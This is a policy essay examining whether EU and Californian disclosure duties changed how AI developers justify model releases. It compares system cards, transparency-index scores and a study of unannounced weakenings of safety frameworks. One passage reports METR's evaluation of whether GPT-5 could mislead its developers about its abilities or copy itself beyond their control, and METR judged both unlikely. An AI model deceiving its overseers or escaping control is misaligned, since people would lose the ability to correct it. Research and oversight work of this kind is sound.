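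In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Verification would address a weakness that publishing the reports could not, because readers would still have to take the scores on trust.

The case for secrecy is weaker for the size of a safety margin and the conditions under which a justification would fail than for test samples and descriptions of attacks. A developer could publish the margin and the conditions now. Otherwise, the public may first learn what a Model Report contained from the reasons the Commission must give if it fines a developer.

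## Did the duties change what developers write?

Developers were publishing system cards before any law required them, so a well-argued card from 2026 doesn't prove that a law improved it. Finding an effect requires comparing the same company's documents from before and after the duties began, and checking what else changed in the meantime.

Comparing GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with later models could not reveal the effect of the Code's arrival, because the EU's rules were already in place when both models came out. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the AI Act's duties began to apply to new models, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Both releases came before SB 53 took effect, so the comparison could reveal an effect of the Californian duty, or of the EU's enforcement powers from August 2026.

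### GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the model's testing at length, but the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra is only the opening of a longer card. The table compares how the two cover cyber risk.

| Element | GPT-5 system card, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra overview, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Stated | Stated |
| Results | Stated | Absent |
| Elicitation | Absent: a warning that scores may be too low, but not by how much | Absent |
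| Decision rule | Absent: no pass mark or safety margin | Absent |
| Safeguards | Inferable: none needed below the High level | Absent: no failure rates |
| Decision-makers | Inferable: the Safety Advisory Group | Absent |
| Conditions for change | Absent | Absent |

By these criteria, OpenAI explained less in 2026 than in 2025, though the full Astra card may later include the missing elements. The full card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published five weeks after SB 53 took effect, is fairer to compare with GPT-5's. The GPT-5.3-Codex card's argument about misuse by hackers lacks the same three elements: elicitation, the decision rule and the conditions for change.

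OpenAI already disclosed a good deal in August 2025. It gave GPT-5's main reasoning model a Linux machine with hacking tools, let it try each of five simulated network attacks 30 times, and reported that the model completed none without hints. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, found that the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The company concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. These disclosures show roughly why OpenAI rated the model below High, but not how many hard challenges the model would have had to solve to change the rating.

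OpenAI also used stock phrases when it released GPT-5. It wrote that it would treat the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, "activating the associated safeguards", and it used the same words for GPT-5.3-Codex six months later. It introduced a warning that its cyber scores were probably too low with "As always, we note". SB 53 can't have caused either phrase, because the governor had not yet signed it.

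METR's passage in the GPT-5 card comes closest to a complete argument. METR examined whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, mislead its developers about its abilities, or copy itself and survive outside their control. It judged all three unlikely and said they would probably remain so after one more improvement no larger than the step from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to GPT-5. This gives the judgment a safety margin and a condition for revisiting it. METR also listed the assumptions it relied on, with OpenAI's assurances about each. The EU Code asks for external evaluation, but METR worked on this for three weeks, so it must have started before the EU's duties applied.

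OpenAI did add one publication for Astra, an account of its preparations that came out some days before the release. In it, OpenAI promised to be "transparent about what risks remain". SB 53 requires a report only by the day of deployment, so the law doesn't explain the early timing.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and later Claude models

Searches found no system card for Claude Opus 5.5, so the comparison has to use the cards Anthropic published between February and July 2026.

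Anthropic released Opus 4.5 under its ASL-3 safety level. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi called this "a non-trivial decision" and reported that Anthropic expected to treat later models, in practice, as having reached the next level for autonomy. Saying in advance how it would treat stronger models comes close to stating a condition under which the decision would change.

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic also made a commitment about future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, apparently concerning written reports on the risk of sabotage by the model. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected its description of this commitment in the Opus 4.6 card and, on the same day, added links to the Opus 4.6 Sabotage Risk Report. That report, one of the most fully argued documents of SB 53's first months, therefore seems to have followed from a promise Anthropic made before the law took effect.

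In May, Anthropic began using a different argument in its summaries, concluding that Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond its most capable model. It used almost the same words for Sonnet 5 in June and made a similar comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5 in July.

In these summaries, Anthropic now compares a new model with an earlier one instead of a fixed threshold. The decision rule has become short and fairly clear, since a new model needs less argument if it is no more capable than one Anthropic has already assessed. But readers have to look up the evidence about the earlier model elsewhere, and a reassuring label can hide a change for the worse. For example, Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk "very low", though higher than that of previous Sonnet models.

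Anthropic might have taken the approach from the EU Code's shortcut for similar models or, just as plausibly, from its own voluntary policy, under which it now assesses its models together in periodic Risk Reports.

### What the systematic studies measured

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data or its risk tests. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, and the companies could then respond. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Anthropic's by 5.

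The fall in scores overstates how much more secretive companies became. Only 9 of the 100 indicators were the same in both years, and 55 were new. The number of companies that submitted their own reports also dropped from 14 to 7, and companies that submit reports tend to score higher.

Companies that had signed the EU Code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not. Signing can hardly explain this gap, because the researchers scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, two months before the final Code came out. Most of the gap also comes from IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, it shrinks to about four points. IBM estimated that it had spent only about $10 million on one of its Granite 3 models, so it probably has no systemic-risk model and no duty to send the AI Office a Model Report.

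Wan and colleagues believed that the Code had had "minimal impact" so far because it was new and nobody could yet impose penalties. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, helped write the Code, so the team had no obvious motive to play down its effect. The one sign of influence they found was that Google had added harmful manipulation, a risk the Code names, to its safety framework.

The index measures disclosure much more than reasoning. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed thresholds for unacceptable risk, and three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) disclosed tests of how well their safeguards worked. A company could earn points for both disclosures without explaining why its results justified a release.

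SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive framework versions. For each material change, Zhu checked whether a reader would learn of it from the company's own account of the revision alone, such as a changelog or an announcement.

Eight of the pairs came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. Companies did not clearly announce 64% of these changes. The figure falls to 30% if vague mentions count as announcements, such as a statement that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. Across all 12 pairs, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

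After SB 53 began requiring developers to justify changes, the share of changes made without a clear announcement rose from 60% to 67%. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few cases. Only two companies had revisions from both before and after the law took effect. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The figures exclude revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up text showing every edit.

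A company can give reasons for a revision and still do badly on this measure. In its largest revision, Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made unilaterally, but it did not clearly announce 58 of the 86 material changes. SB 53 requires a company to explain why its framework changed but not to list the changes, so an explanation like this could satisfy the law.

xAI did not explain its June 2026 revision at all, and Zhu counted 44 material changes in it. This may have breached SB 53, if xAI is a large developer under the law and the revision as a whole was a material modification.

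Zhu was the only human coder and used Anthropic's Claude models to help code the documents, including Anthropic's own. When other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. They agreed with Zhu much more often about whether the company had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is the more reliable one.

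The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses nine leading AI companies. According to KQED, an edition from the first half of 2026 or shortly after found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. This finding is about commitments rather than the reasons developers give for releasing models, but it is relevant to those reasons because a promise to stop at a particular point is the easiest kind of decision rule to check.

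### What else could explain the changes?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that system cards have become common practice, so habit explains much of what developers publish. A disclosure law could change more at companies that published less. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, cites Mistral, which published benchmark scores for its Mixtral model in late 2023 but little about safety testing.

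Meta may be the best place to look for an effect of SB 53. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave Meta no points for disclosing the safeguards on its Llama 4 model. In April 2026, Meta published a safety report on Muse Spark with an explicit conclusion about the remaining risk. Meta has not signed the EU Code, so if a duty to publish prompted the report, it was probably California's. But Meta had also changed how it released its models. Anyone could download Llama 4, while Meta assessed Muse Spark for use in its own assistant, where safeguards can be more effective and Meta has more to write about them.

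More capable models also need longer explanations under the companies' own rules. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and wrote a separate section on its biological safeguards, summarising an internal report that had informed the Safety Advisory Group's judgement. The model was below High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's account of that risk ends with the test results. The same laws applied to both risks, so the rating is the more likely reason for the difference.

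By the time of Astra, cybersecurity was the risk that needed explaining. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) links the new rating to stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of how it uses tools. The Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI another reason to add and describe such protections. In its account of the attack, quoted by KQED, OpenAI wrote that it needed stronger cyber protections during evaluations and better monitoring of internal tests. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack.

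Companies also rewrote the policies they report against. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for a model that substantially accelerated AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Zhu found that it later replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its levels. After a change like that, a system card can look just as complete, but readers can no longer check the results against a specific number.

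Even if the duties had an effect, it would be hard to attribute to one regime, because the EU's duties and SB 53 began five months apart and cover many of the same companies. The best evidence would be wording that only one law could have supplied, and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework contains some. In it, Anthropic commits to a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in language that Zhu found almost identical to SB 53's. This is the clearest sign that a duty changed what a developer wrote, but the passage concerns changes to a framework, not the reasons for releasing a model.

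### Why a disclosure duty can produce formulaic text

Formulaic text can be the safest to publish. If a company claims that its filter blocks 99% of attack requests, a test can prove it wrong and a plaintiff can quote it in court. A claim that the safeguards are robust is much harder to disprove. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities partly because reporting a risk could invite lawsuits from customers it harms. Twelve of the 13 companies they studied published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release.

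Vague legal standards make this worse. If a law requires a "summary" without defining it, the cautious choice is to copy wording that has not been penalized before. Reusing text also saves work. Charnock and colleagues expect each further report on internal models to take little work, because developers could draw on system cards and other reports they already write. But reuse also makes it easy to carry an old conclusion over to a new model without reconsidering it.

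Developers also gain little from writing a specific explanation if nobody can check it. Shen and colleagues describe an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring it is accurate. Outsiders who can only query a finished model often cannot verify claims about its training data. They would have similar trouble checking how hard testers tried to bring out its abilities.

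None of this has to be intentional. Zhu considers the possibility that staff who write a changelog record the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. That would explain why changes go unannounced, but not why weakenings go unannounced more often than strengthenings. A better fit is the theory, from the study of organisations, that an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. Zhu still doesn't infer bad faith, since staff may just be keener to write about new safeguards.

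The nearest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess their systemic risks every year, pay for an independent audit, and publish reports on both, with confidential material removed. Like AI developers, the platforms face legal risk and have to interpret broad terms, but outsiders can read their reports. If those reports are formulaic as well, publishing the EU's Model Reports would not be enough to improve their reasoning. If the platforms' reports have become more specific each year, auditors and public readers may matter more than the exact wording of a duty.

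Research on older disclosure laws gives some reason for pessimism. Shen and colleagues cite Fung and others, who analyzed 18 transparency policies and found that poor information and loopholes often made public disclosures ineffective and even counterproductive. Shen and colleagues also cite Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that most people find the many mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. This objection is weaker for system cards, since a few specialists can read them on everyone else's behalf.

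### The case for a written record

Even a poor explanation lets outsiders hold a company to what it wrote. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside the company can check. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because published frameworks and reports give regulators a written record to use if a claim later proves false or incomplete.

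Outsiders have already used this record. thezvi compared Anthropic's policy with the card for Opus 4.8 and found that the company had reworded its weapons threshold. Zhu's study could not have been done without the frameworks that companies published.

This kind of checking works only if the old texts remain available. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had changed a file's text without giving it a new version label, and in two of them the changes were material. Anthropic lists the changes between four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list. OpenAI dates its edits to the Astra card. On 22 September, for example, it noted that it had updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions.

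Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The AI Office could compile this list itself, because signatories already send it every framework update. A list would have made several of the changes described here easier to find. It would help less with release decisions for which the developer had stated no rule.
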